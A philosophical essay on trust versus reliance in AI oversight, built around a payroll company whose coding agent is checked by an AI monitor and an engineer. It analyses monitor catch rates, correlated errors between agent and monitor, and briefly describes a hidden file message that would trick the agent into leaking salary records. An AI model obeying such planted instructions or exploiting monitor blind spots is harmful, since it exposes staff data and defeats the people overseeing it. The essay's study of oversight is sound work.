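# When Reliance on a System Without Agency Counts as Trust in AI Oversight

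## Reliance, trust and oversight: the basic distinctions

Most philosophers understand trust as a way of depending on someone that goes beyond expecting them to perform. People depend on chairs, timetables and the weather without trusting them, except in a loose sense, and they can depend on another person in the same way. Whether people can trust artificial intelligence (AI) as they trust a person, or only depend on it as they depend on a chair, has become a practical question, because companies now give AI systems long pieces of work and use other AI systems to check the results. The people in charge then depend on a great deal that they never look at. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) describes an exponential rise in reliance on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but treats whether anyone should trust it as a separate question and, as the title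 indicates, answers no.

### A coding agent, a monitor and an engineer

Suppose a company that sells payroll software uses a coding agent, an AI system that takes a task in plain language and then writes, runs and revises code with little further direction. On an ordinary day the agent makes two hundred changes to the company's program. A second AI system, the monitor, examines each change and flags any that look suspicious, such as one that switches off a security test or sends salary data to an unfamiliar address. It flags ten, and an engineer reads those and approves, corrects or rejects them. The other hundred and ninety go live without anyone reading them.

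The engineer depends on the agent to write changes that work and do no harm. She depends on the monitor to flag the bad changes, and above all on its silence, because a change goes through when the monitor doesn't flag it. The company's customers depend on the company to pay their staff correctly, and may not know that either system exists. Everyone in the story depends on the developers who built the agent and the monitor and told buyers what the two systems could do.

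The software industry uses "agent" for a system that acts over many steps towards a goal. Philosophers who hold that people can trust only agents usually mean a being with motives and commitments, whom others can hold to account. The company's system may be called an agent in the industry's sense, but that does not show that it is one in the philosophers' sense.

### Reliance

Many philosophers take their account of reliance from Richard Holton, who wrote in 1994 that relying on an event requires only planning on it, or working "around the supposition that it will" happen (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*). More generally, A relies on X to do something when A acts on the supposition that X will do it. X can be nearly anything. A skipper who sails at high water relies on the tide, and a commuter relies on the bus driver and on the bus. Pettit (2004) saw no marked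 difference between relying on a person to show some trait and relying on a bridge, a clock or the weather.

Pettit, however, tied reliance to a "more or less confident belief" that the thing will perform. Holton's version requires only a supposition, which one can act on while doubting it. This fits the engineer better, because she relies on the monitor whatever she believes about it. She may suspect that it misses things, but she cannot read two hundred changes a day, so she releases software as if any change it does not flag were safe.

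Circumstances can force people to rely on something they would rather not rely on, whereas trust involves willingness. Faulkner draws this contrast in *The Problem of Trust*, following Bernard Williams. His examples of trust include leaving a closed diary where one's partner will see it, and not asking for a second quote when a mechanic says the car needs a lot of work. Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, from which much of the later debate descends, concludes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." In its example, someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, but people go on buying food there, with suspicion, because the neighbourhood has nowhere else to buy it.

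The epistemologist Sanford Goldberg has argued that accepting what a speaker tells us differs, in ways that matter to knowledge, from accepting an instrument's reading. This is a reason for caution about grouping people and devices together. A monitor has features of both. It may attach a fluent paragraph to each flag, so that its output reads like a colleague's note, but when an engineer takes the absence of flags to mean that nothing is wrong, this seems more like relying on a smoke alarm.

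### The extra factor

Most philosophers think trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as Katherine Hawley put it, but they disagree about the factor. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, calls the family of majority views "reliance + agential capacities", because nearly every candidate, from goodwill to keeping a commitment, is something only an agent could supply. On these views, a person who talks of trusting a car engine to start is either speaking metaphorically or crediting the engine with capacities it lacks. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Jones was thinking of firms and government bodies, but the phrase could also cover AI systems that come to have the right capacities.

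Baier offered a test for what trust adds to reliance. People who trust can be betrayed, or at least let down, whereas people who merely rely can only be disappointed. In the best-known example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours supposedly used his very regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but they could not have said that he had let them down or betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on any goodwill towards them. The example separates relying on a person's habits from trusting that person, and so shows that reliance on a person, even a scrupulous one like Kant, is not always trust.

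Baier's test concerns whether a feeling of betrayal is fitting, not whether people have it. An engineer who has worked with a coding agent for a year may well feel betrayed when it deletes a customer database, but that feeling may make no more sense than anger at a shelf that gives way under a vase. Because the test depends on which reactions are fitting, it can only sort cases in which people already agree about whom one can betray. It doesn't settle the dispute over AI systems, because anyone who thinks such systems can have commitments will also think they can betray.

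Some philosophers reject the test's verdicts even in familiar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a possible exception in "therapeutic" trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car, half expecting misuse, in the hope that the loan will encourage responsibility. If the teenager dents it, the parents may have no claim to feel betrayed. Viehoff reports that on several recent accounts, which do not require an agent, the people of Königsberg did trust Kant if they had stopped checking or thinking about whether he would appear. On "risk-assessment" views, by contrast, trusting people is just judging that relying on them carries little risk, which leaves little or no distinction between trust and reliance.

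A deeper objection is that trust may not contain reliance. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises the puzzle that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. The engineer can decide to rely on the monitor because the release is due on Friday, but it is much harder to see how the deadline could give her a reason to trust it. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and treats trust as a basic stance that no formula of the form "reliance plus something" can capture. These objections weaken the formula more than the distinction between trust and reliance, which they sharpen. Because a company may rely on a system just to meet a deadline, its reliance is poor evidence that anyone there trusts the system.

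Philosophers draw the distinction between reliance and trust in very different places, but de Fine Licht and Brülde (2021), in *On Defining “Reliance” and “Trust”*, give two reasons for keeping it that carry over to AI. First, people respond to breaches of trust with blame and to breaches of reliance with disappointment, so anyone who wants to predict the response to a failure needs to know which was involved. Second, some forms of reliance are compatible with force but trust is not, so an organisation that wants more of one or the other has to know which it is promoting.

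### Trust to do what, and trust that someone deserves

People seldom trust anyone completely. Philosophers usually analyse trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Baier preferred "A trusts B with valued thing C", which draws attention to what A stands to lose. A minority holds that two-place trust (A trusts B) is more basic. Faulkner argues that an infant trusts its mother without having any particular task in mind.

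The three-place form, in which A trusts B to do X, is more useful for oversight, whichever form came first. The engineer needs to know the task before she can answer "Do you trust the AI?" She may have good reason to rely on the agent to rename variables but none to rely on it to change who can see salary records. She relies on the monitor to catch code that leaks data, but it may be useless at catching code that miscalculates holiday pay.

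Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the one who receives it. Either can exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "trustworthy" in a thin sense, on which someone is trustworthy for me if and only if I can trust them. It lists two clear conditions for being trustworthy, which are competence to do what others trust one to do and willingness to do it. Many philosophers add that one must be willing for the right sort of reason. The competence condition applies easily to a monitor, but the willingness condition does not obviously apply, and most of the argument about AI and trust starts from this difference.

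Because trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, an instance of trust can be judged by three standards. Trust is *plausible* when the conditions that make it possible exist, which they do not between parties who feel only antagonism. It is *justified* when the person who trusts has good reason to, such as good evidence. It is *well-grounded* when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of how research on coding tools uses the word, equates well-grounded trust with what psychologists call calibrated trust and stresses that it is independent of justified trust. Someone who trusts a tool to the right degree by luck, without evidence, has well-grounded trust that is not justified.

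In the payroll company, the strength of someone's evidence about the monitor may not match how good the monitor is. An engineer who has tested it on hundreds of deliberately faulty changes, and seen it catch nearly all of them, has good evidence, but the monitor might still miss one kind of fault that nobody thought to plant. Her colleague, who never looked at a test result and likes the monitor's tidy interface, might be depending on an excellent monitor without good evidence that it is.

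Both standards also apply to plain reliance, with "will perform" in place of "is trustworthy". Reliance is warranted when good evidence supports it, and a company can gather such evidence about a monitor without determining anything about its character. Plausibility, by contrast, concerns whether a coding agent or a monitor is the kind of thing that can receive trust, and a company cannot determine that from test results unless it is clear what trust requires.

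### Plain reliance, interpersonal trust and security-based trust

Much of what people call trust doesn't rest on a track record or on anyone's goodwill. Bruce Schneier's *AI and Trust* (2023) distinguishes four systems that let people depend on one another: innate morals, concern for reputation, laws, and security technologies that constrain behaviour. Morals and reputation support trust between individuals. Laws and security technologies make people act as a trustworthy person would, whatever their character, and they scale to societies of strangers.

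This second kind of dependence can be called security-based trust, though Baier would not have called it trust. After the poisonings, shoppers may count on the new security guards to frighten off would-be poisoners, but for Baier this is reliance on fear, which people fall back on once trust has gone. The disagreement is partly about words, but this kind of dependence is real and differs from plain reliance in what supports it. Someone may plainly rely on a clock because of its record or its mechanism. Someone who depends on a cashier because the till logs every sale and theft leads to dismissal has reason to stop depending on them if the log breaks.

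Plain reliance, security-based dependence and interpersonal trust can all be present at once, as Baier observed of the shopkeeper, whose customers rely on his concern for profit and also trust him not to want them harmed. The engineer's reliance on the agent is plain when she depends on it because of its good record, and security-based when she depends on it because it has no access to the live salary database. She has interpersonal trust in a colleague when he promises to cover her reviews during her holiday and she leaves without a second thought.

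### Oversight as checking

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when necessary. European law now requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Software and other people may assist the overseers. For example, a person at a screen can stop a single bad output, while developers study error rates over weeks and retrain the system. In this framework, the ability to intervene depends on understanding when action is needed and having the control to act. In the payroll company, the monitor is part of the oversight, and the engineer can intervene only where the monitor or some later disaster has drawn her attention.

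Oversight is a kind of checking, and trust seems to begin where checking stops. Baier (1991), in her lectures *Trust*, called trust "an alternative to vigilance" and to reliance on the threat of sanctions. In an example from the Internet encyclopedia, A trusts B to drive straight home after work, then secretly follows B's car the whole way to make sure. It is then hard to say that A was trusting B at all. If that is right, an organisation can trust its AI systems only to the extent that it gives up overseeing them. Yet Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of effective oversight as one in which people correct faulty outputs "while trusting well-functioning AI", which requires both oversight and trust.

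Trust and monitoring may not always conflict. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, trust is lost only past "a certain threshold perhaps", so an occasional glance may be compatible with it. Some precautions also involve no monitoring. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car reduces the loss from a crash without spying on the driver, and keeping a copy of yesterday's software ready to restore is a similar precaution. The model of trust that Roger Mayer and colleagues developed for organisations explicitly separates trust from monitoring, as the review of coding assistants points out, so a manager can trust an employee whose work she also inspects. Baier described trusting as a willingness "to delay the accounting for a while", which still allows for checking later. A weekly look at the agent's error rate may leave room for trust that a line-by-line review would not.

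The payroll company's arrangement complicates the puzzle further, because the engineer checks one system by relying on another. The monitor has examined the 190 unflagged changes, but she has not examined the monitor's work. If she added a second monitor to check the first, the second monitor's work would be unexamined instead. If she read 20 randomly chosen unflagged changes every week, she would have better evidence for relying on the monitor, but on the stricter accounts of trust she would also be trusting it less.

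## Competence: when the evidence supports relying on a system

If the engineer reads 20 unflagged changes every week, she gathers evidence about how well the monitor does its job. Of the conditions philosophers propose for trust, competence is the easiest for artefacts to meet, since a thermometer can measure temperature well without being willing to.

Competence in people can include moral skill. Karen Jones pointed out that someone we trust to be honest or caring has to know what honesty or care requires. A monitor for payroll code may need something similar, because whether a change that copies salary records is suspicious depends on who ought to see them. The company can test for this by running the monitor on a few hundred changes that people have already judged and counting how often its results match their judgments.

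### Competence at a particular task

A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to competence. If 2% of the coding agent's changes were harmful, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of all changes but would catch none of the harmful ones. The engineer needs to know the monitor's catch rate (the share of harmful changes it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless changes it flags). She needs both figures measured on code like her company's.

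A system's reliability can depend heavily on where it is used. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though IBM exaggerated many of its merits. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, because the people who build and maintain it bring the habits and assumptions of one place to it. Similarly, a monitor that does well on a bank's code may do badly on a payroll company's.

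Users also need to know the limits of a tool's competence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) allows that people may treat a system as an authority on a task if they understand well enough what it can and cannot do. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes deference to AI depend on demonstrated reliability in the relevant domain, among other conditions, and adds that users have good reason to hold back when these conditions are not met. An engineer therefore has good reason not to rely on a monitor with no track record.

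### Looking inside the system or at its record

Most current AI models are opaque. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask the reader to imagine halting such a program at some point. Nobody could fully describe its state at that moment, reconstruct the previous state or predict the next one. It is therefore not obvious what could justify believing the program's output.

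Transparency is one proposed basis for relying on a system. On Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown the path through the algorithm that led to it and the person has reason to believe that the algorithm took that path. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes a method that measures how much each input influenced a result. In its example, a program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as low-income despite his $14,000 in capital gains. The analysis showed that his marital status, relationship and education had counted most, though someone might have suspected that the program had used his country of origin.

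Such findings are useful, but Durán and Pozzi doubt that they can justify belief in the output. The explaining tool is itself an algorithm, which may be biased or omit something important. Someone has to check it, perhaps with another tool that also needs checking. The engineer faces the same regress when she considers adding a second monitor. Even a correct account of how a system reached its answer does not show that the answer is right. A doctor might learn that a program classified a mole as a melanoma because it was asymmetrical and more than 6 mm across, and still not know whether the mole is a melanoma.

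Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek proposed for computer simulations in 2018, adapts a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. On this view, a person is justified in believing an opaque algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true. Durán and Jongsma imagine a "dose-AI" that calculates chemotherapy doses. The medical staff cannot retrace its calculations, but they are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable.

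Someone still has to establish that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek proposed four indicators, which can be applied to the monitor as follows:

- Verification and validation. Verification compares a system's results with known solutions, and validation compares them with data from the world. The company could plant known faults in old code and see which ones the monitor flags, then check its judgements of real changes against what later went wrong.
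- Robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model. If the monitor stops flagging a data leak when someone renames a variable, its earlier success meant little.
- A record of past use, including failures. It covers the methods that went into the system as well as the system itself, so the company can learn something from how similar monitors have done elsewhere.
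- Expert knowledge. A security specialist might notice that the planted faults are cruder than anything a real attacker would write.

Durán holds that accuracy alone does not justify believing a system's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result wasn't mere overfitting. Durán still holds that the network gives no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used no knowledge of either. Likewise, if one person wrote all the planted faults, the payroll company's monitor might do well just by picking up that person's style.

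Durán and Pozzi raise two problems for computational reliabilism. A system may count as reliable overall and yet tell a cancer patient that she is healthy, and it isn't clear whether her doctors may still rely on it as before. Assessors also rarely have every relevant indicator of reliability, so they may give too much weight to the few they have, a problem Durán and Pozzi call the "tyranny of the few".

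### When the system or its task changes

Transparency and computational reliabilism are both easiest to apply to a system that does one job and stays the same. The coding agent may correct a date format one day and rewrite the tax calculations the next, and its developer may replace the underlying model between the two tasks.

Transparency remains useful in one respect when a system changes, because an explanation concerns the output at hand. A good explanation of today's flag is evidence even if the monitor is a day old. But the engineer mostly relies on the monitor's silence, and to justify that she would have to read 190 explanations of why it did not flag a change, which would take much of the time the monitor saves her. The explanations may also be wrong. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that the written reasoning of current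 models can be a plausible-sounding explanation of an answer the model had already reached.

Computational reliabilism deals with silence more easily, since evidence of a high catch rate supports relying on the absence of a flag. It has more difficulty with change, because Durán understands reliability as a propensity to give good results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. Specialists can roughly specify that range for dose-AI, but nobody can list in advance the tasks a coding agent will receive.

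Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat a person working with an AI system as a single process, and its past successes as evidence that the process is reliable for a given task. They stress that performance figures summarise past cases in which people eventually learned the right answer, so a decision-maker can't determine from them whether to rely on the system in the case at hand. It is also poorly understood how long good performance will last when the system, its users or the data change. They therefore want evaluators to report stability under updates as well as accuracy.

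For the payroll company, this means repeating its tests. Rerunning the planted faults after each update is easy, but the company also needs new faults whenever the agent starts a new kind of work. Marchal and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale, with agreed thresholds of competence for each domain before wide deployment, expert-supervised and adversarial tests, and assessment over time. Where AI systems come to know more than people do, Marchal and colleagues suggest judging the process instead, by whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. A form of transparency therefore matters again when nobody has the answers needed to compile a record.

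### Epistemic trust

Evidence of this kind bears on whether to believe what a system reports, and some philosophers think we should trust AI only in that respect. Alvarado (2022), in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, argues that if we trust AI at all, we should give it only epistemic trust, which Torsten Wilholt defined as trust in something strictly as a provider of information or knowledge. The argument rests on a premise Alvarado defends in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2022), that AI is above all a technology for enhancing people's capacities as knowers, whereas a bulldozer enhances their physical abilities. If so, we should not model trust in AI on trust in a friend, in a drug, or in a doctor as someone who provides care.

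Alvarado leaves open whether any AI system deserves epistemic trust. For Alvarado, the question is what the system is for, and being an artefact does not by itself rule out trust. Mark Ryan, by contrast, holds that people can have at most "rational" trust in AI, based on something like a cost-benefit analysis, and that this is just reliance.

The claim suits the monitor, whose whole job is to report to the engineer which changes look dangerous, so a false report does harm only if someone relies on it. It suits the coding agent less well, because the agent changes the company's program, and a faulty change can send salary data to the wrong address regardless of what anyone believes.

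Marchal and colleagues at Google do consider systems that act, though mainly as producers of knowledge. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals such as acquiring knowledge without sustained human input, and that shapes the information environment. They argue that to be trustworthy, such an agent must show competence in its domain. People must also be able to prove it wrong, so it should supply an audit trail and state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. It should also be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its beliefs, as an epistemically virtuous person would.

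Marchal and colleagues define this last requirement, honesty, by behaviour, regardless of the agent's internal states. A company could therefore test for honesty much as it tests for accuracy, for example by checking whether the monitor admits uncertainty about code in an unfamiliar language. Honesty in this sense seems to be part of a system's competence.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

A justified belief that a system is reliable does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both could say they were putting safety first.

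The sociologist James Coleman's *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) treats the decision to place trust as a bet. Suppose the other party will perform with probability p, and you gain G if they do and lose L if they don't. Placing trust is rational if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently if p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G. Diego Gambetta, in a 1988 essay, similarly described trust as a level of subjective probability, formed before one can check, that someone will act as hoped. He thought the level needed for cooperation varies with the circumstances.

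Suppose that the engineer takes 10 minutes to read a change and always spots harm when she reads, and that a harmful change creates 2,400 minutes (40 hours) of extra work if it goes live. She saves 10 minutes by not reading a harmless change, but loses 2,390 minutes overall by not reading a harmful one. By Coleman's rule, skipping is worthwhile only if the odds that the change is harmless are better than 239 to 1, which means that under about 0.42% of unread changes are harmful.

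If 2% of the agent's changes are harmful and she has no monitor, she should read every change, but each day's two hundred would take 33 hours to read. The table shows what happens over 10,000 changes, or fifty days' work, if she adds a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Monitor | Harmful changes not flagged | All changes not flagged | Share harmful | Hours to read them all | Hours lost if nobody does |
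|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10,000 | 2% | 1,667 | 8,000 |
| Catches 75% | 50 | 9,360 | 0.53% | 1,560 | 2,000 |
| Catches 90% | 20 | 9,330 | 0.21% | 1,555 | 800 |

The engineer does better to leave unflagged changes unread when the monitor's catch rate is 90%, but at 75% the company would do better to pay people to read them all. The break-even catch rate is about 80%, and it depends on the share of the agent's changes that are harmful. If an update raised that share from 2% to 4%, the company would no longer gain by relying on the 90% monitor, although the monitor itself had not changed.

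The engineer still has to find out which situation she is in. If she reads about 720 randomly chosen unflagged changes and finds nothing harmful, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.42% of unflagged changes are harmful. The reading would take 120 hours, or 36 weeks at 20 changes a week, and the developers may update both systems in that time. Even if the true rate were 0.21%, she would have only about a one in five chance of finding no harmful changes in the 720.

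Planting faults is a quicker way to measure the catch rate. If the monitor catches 90 out of 100, the company can be more than 95% confident that it catches over 80% of faults of that kind. The test doesn't show how common harmful changes are or whether real ones resemble the planted ones. In practice, people don't base their reliance on such calculations, and in experiments they have often followed AI advice that was wrong.

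The calculation also assumes that every harmful change causes the same loss. Suppose that one in a hundred exposes the entire salary database and causes a thousand times the loss of the others. The average loss from a harmful change rises to about 26,400 minutes, and the threshold falls to about 0.04%. Even the monitor that catches 90% of harmful changes then lets through more than five times as many as the threshold allows. Being right most of the time, which is all that computational reliabilism requires of a reliable algorithm, can therefore be far too low a standard for relying on one.

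### Errors that the agent and the monitor share

A monitor's competence also depends on whose work it is checking. If the agent and the monitor both learned from the same public code, the agent may repeat insecure habits common in that code and the monitor may fail to flag them. The monitor might then catch 90% of the faults that a security specialist planted but only 75% of the agent's own, which is enough to make relying on it a mistake.

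There is evidence that language models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard's data, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

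Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When they used models as judges, the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. These findings come mostly from question-answering tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often a monitor reviewing code would share the agent's errors. They do make it unsafe to assume that the monitor's errors are independent of the agent's.

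In 2026 Marchal and colleagues warned, without measuring it, that wide reliance on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives could produce epistemic "monocultures", in which everyone gathers and weighs evidence in the same way. Agreement between systems would then be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that the payroll company adds a second monitor that also catches 90% of harmful changes. If its errors are independent of the original's, it should catch 18 of the 20 changes that the original missed. If it also misses half of those 20, it will catch only ten. The two catch rates would not reveal this overlap, but the company can measure it by running both monitors on the same faults and comparing which ones each missed.

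### Whether competence is enough for trust

Suppose the company has done all this and has excellent evidence that the monitor is good enough. Many philosophers would say it has shown only that the monitor is reliable, and that the extra factor needed for trust is still missing. Durán and Pozzi make the same point about physicians, whom we do not trust merely because they went to medical school. On this view, no evidence about catch rates could be enough for trust, because it is the wrong kind of evidence.

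Risk-assessment theorists reply that nothing more is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Gambetta among those who think the central question about trustworthiness is how likely the other party is to be motivated to perform, whatever the motive. If a system has no motives, the only remaining question is how likely it is to perform. When the engineer decides whether to skip reviewing a change the monitor didn't flag, she needs to know how probable harm is and how severe it would be. Learning that the monitor wished her well would matter to that decision only if it changed the probability.

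According to Durán and Pozzi, Philip Nickel and colleagues objected in 2010 that an account of trust as rational calculation can't explain why it is fitting to feel betrayed by malice and angry at negligence. A risk-assessment theorist could answer that the account is about when to rely on someone, not what people may feel or demand after a failure.

This answer works for the decision to skip a change when there are good figures, but less well when there are none. If the engineer asks a conscientious colleague to review a kind of code he has never seen, she can expect him to take care and to tell her if he isn't competent to review it, because she knows that he wants to do the job properly. A risk-assessment theorist can count his motivation as evidence about how likely he is to do so. The company has no such evidence about the monitor when the agent takes on a new kind of work, unless a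 monitor can also have something like goodwill or a commitment to the task.

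## Goodwill, commitment and obligation: can a system have what trust expects?

When the engineer asks a conscientious colleague to review code of a kind he has never seen, she counts on more than his record. Some philosophers think she counts on a motive, such as his goodwill towards her. Others think she counts on his commitment to do the job, which she may hold him to whatever his motives are. Those who deny that people can trust AI systems argue that a system can have neither such a motive nor such a commitment.

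### What trust might expect

Baier held that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. A comedian, an advertiser and a blackmailer all depend on how other people react, but this isn't trust, because they count on amusement, desire or fear. The goodwill can be slight, and Baier's examples of trust include asking a stranger for directions in a foreign city and laying down one's arms under a white flag. In both cases people give others a chance to harm them without expecting anyone to take it.

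In 1996, Karen Jones kept goodwill and added that the trusted person must be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". Jones later abandoned goodwill because friendly feeling seems too narrow a motive to explain trust in general, and she called a goodwill broad enough to include conscientiousness and benevolence "a meaningless catchall". Her later work keeps the idea of being counted on. On this view, versions of which Philip Pettit and Paul Faulkner also hold, trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. They may act out of love, duty or conscientiousness, but an indifferent or hostile person would not see the reason.

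On Richard Holton's account, the truster's attitude distinguishes trust from mere reliance. To trust people is to rely on them from the "participant stance", which means treating them as responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail.

For Katherine Hawley, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work and whose leftovers you eat. You rely on the colleague, but you would have no reason to feel betrayed on a day without leftovers. You might feel betrayed if the two of you regularly ate together and the colleague had told you what to expect tomorrow. Hawley counts people as trustworthy if they act in line with their commitments, whatever their motives.

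Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest. In his view, I trust you when I expect you to take my interests into account because you want our relationship to continue, which makes my interests part of yours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has a self-interested reason to serve most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

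### The trickster, the doctor and the unwanted duty

Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on your goodwill without trusting you. A caller who pretends to be stranded and asks for money expects you to be kind, and even to be moved by the thought that he is counting on you, so Jones's addition doesn't seem to exclude him. Zac Cogley's amendment does, because it requires people who trust to believe that the other person owes them goodwill, and the trickster doesn't believe this. Hawley can exclude him too, since the trickster doesn't think you have committed yourself to paying.

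A trickster from outside the company could also hide a message in a file that the payroll agent will read, claiming that a sick employee urgently needs a copy of the salary records. The trickster would rely on the coding agent's helpfulness without trusting the agent. Helpfulness towards whoever asks is therefore a poor substitute for goodwill towards the people who depend on the agent.

Onora O'Neill denied that trust needs goodwill. A patient may know that her doctor finds her irritating and still trust him to treat her properly, because he takes his profession seriously. Hawley can explain this easily, since a doctor's role brings commitments. So can Margaret Urban Walker, who thinks trusting people means expecting them to act as they should, from motives that can include "pride in one's role" and even fear of penalties. Similarly, the engineer doesn't need the monitor to like her.

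Trust can also be unwelcome. In another of Hawley's cases, a man has come to rely on his partner to make dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person, as Holton requires, but she has never agreed to cook and does not want dinner to become a matter of trust between them. Goodwill can't explain her objection, because she objects to his counting on her, not to his thinking well of her. Hawley's account explains it, since she has no commitment to cook.

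Baier accepted that people can receive trust they never wanted, but suggested that proper trust gives them a chance to refuse it. A coding agent does something like refusing when it replies that it cannot do a task safely without test data. The monitor cannot refuse because it runs automatically on every change.

Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to Hawley. After a navy veteran's ship sank, he and other enlisted men struggled in the water while the officers sat in lifeboats, relatively safe. The rescuers had a commitment to save the officers first. The veteran trusted them to break it, and felt betrayed when they kept it. The payroll company's customers might similarly count on the coding agent to depart from its instructions if following them would leave staff unpaid.

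Hawley's account handles more of these cases than the others do, and it is also the least demanding about the inner life of the person trusted. It therefore seems to give AI systems their best chance of qualifying for trust.

### The argument that people can only rely on AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, and Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argue that no AI system qualifies. In outline, their argument is:

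1. To trust something is to rely on it while expecting something more from it, such as goodwill or the meeting of an obligation.
2. AI systems cannot have or do what trust expects.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Ryan lists five components of trust: confidence that the other party will perform, belief in its competence, vulnerability to what it does, the possibility of betrayal, and an expectation about its motive. AI can meet the first three, but they amount only to "rational" trust, which Ryan counts as reliance. Ryan's example, from Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff may be able to predict his behaviour accurately, but they do not trust him.

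On accounts based on goodwill, the trusted party must be moved by the trust, have the trusting person's interests at heart, and act out of goodwill. Ryan grants that people can program a system to have motivational states and to imitate emotional reactions. But Ryan argues that such a system does not consciously feel anything, and that "decisions made by AI do not matter to it".

On accounts that base trust on what the trusted party ought to do, that party must understand the relationship. It must also be free to decide whether to do what it was trusted to do, since breaking trust is sometimes right, as when a friend's secret turns out to be that he has kidnapped a politician. Finally, it must be a fit target for blame. Ryan thinks the people who develop and use an AI system are responsible for its failures, and worries that calling the system trustworthy would let them escape that responsibility.

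Hatherley applies similar reasoning to medicine, arguing that AI systems have no goodwill towards patients and no interest in a relationship with them because they "lack motivation entirely". Trust also creates obligations, and an AI system can't bear them. If it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise. Hatherley also quotes Hardin, who said he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if its programmers had made it discover and serve his interests.

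The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject the claim about what trust requires or the claim about what AI lacks.

### Obligations that come from a function

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, raises three objections to Hatherley. The first is that people can trust artificial agents on Mark Coeckelbergh's functionalist account, where calling an artificial agent trustworthy means believing that it will do what people suppose and expect it to do. Mainz concedes that this may reduce trust to reliability, and stays neutral on whether it does.

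Mainz also asks why it should matter whether anyone can trust medical AI, since we mostly care whether its outputs are accurate and consistent. Mainz compares complaining that it isn't trustworthy to "criticising your beloved vintage sports car for not loving you back". Like the risk-assessment theorists' answer, this argument is weaker when the payroll agent starts a kind of work that nobody has tested.

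Mainz's remaining objection is that trust does not create obligations. Jones, a doctor, and his patient Smith are both Jehovah's Witnesses. Smith will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter, and he declines it. He trusts Jones not to tell his wife Clara, an atheist, that a transfusion was possible. Jones keeps quiet and Smith dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Smith's trust gave Jones a moral duty to keep this from Clara. The example damages Hatherley's claim that trust creates obligations, but Hatherley could adopt something like Hawley's view, on which we trust people to meet commitments they already have. It would still be unclear how an AI system could have such commitments.

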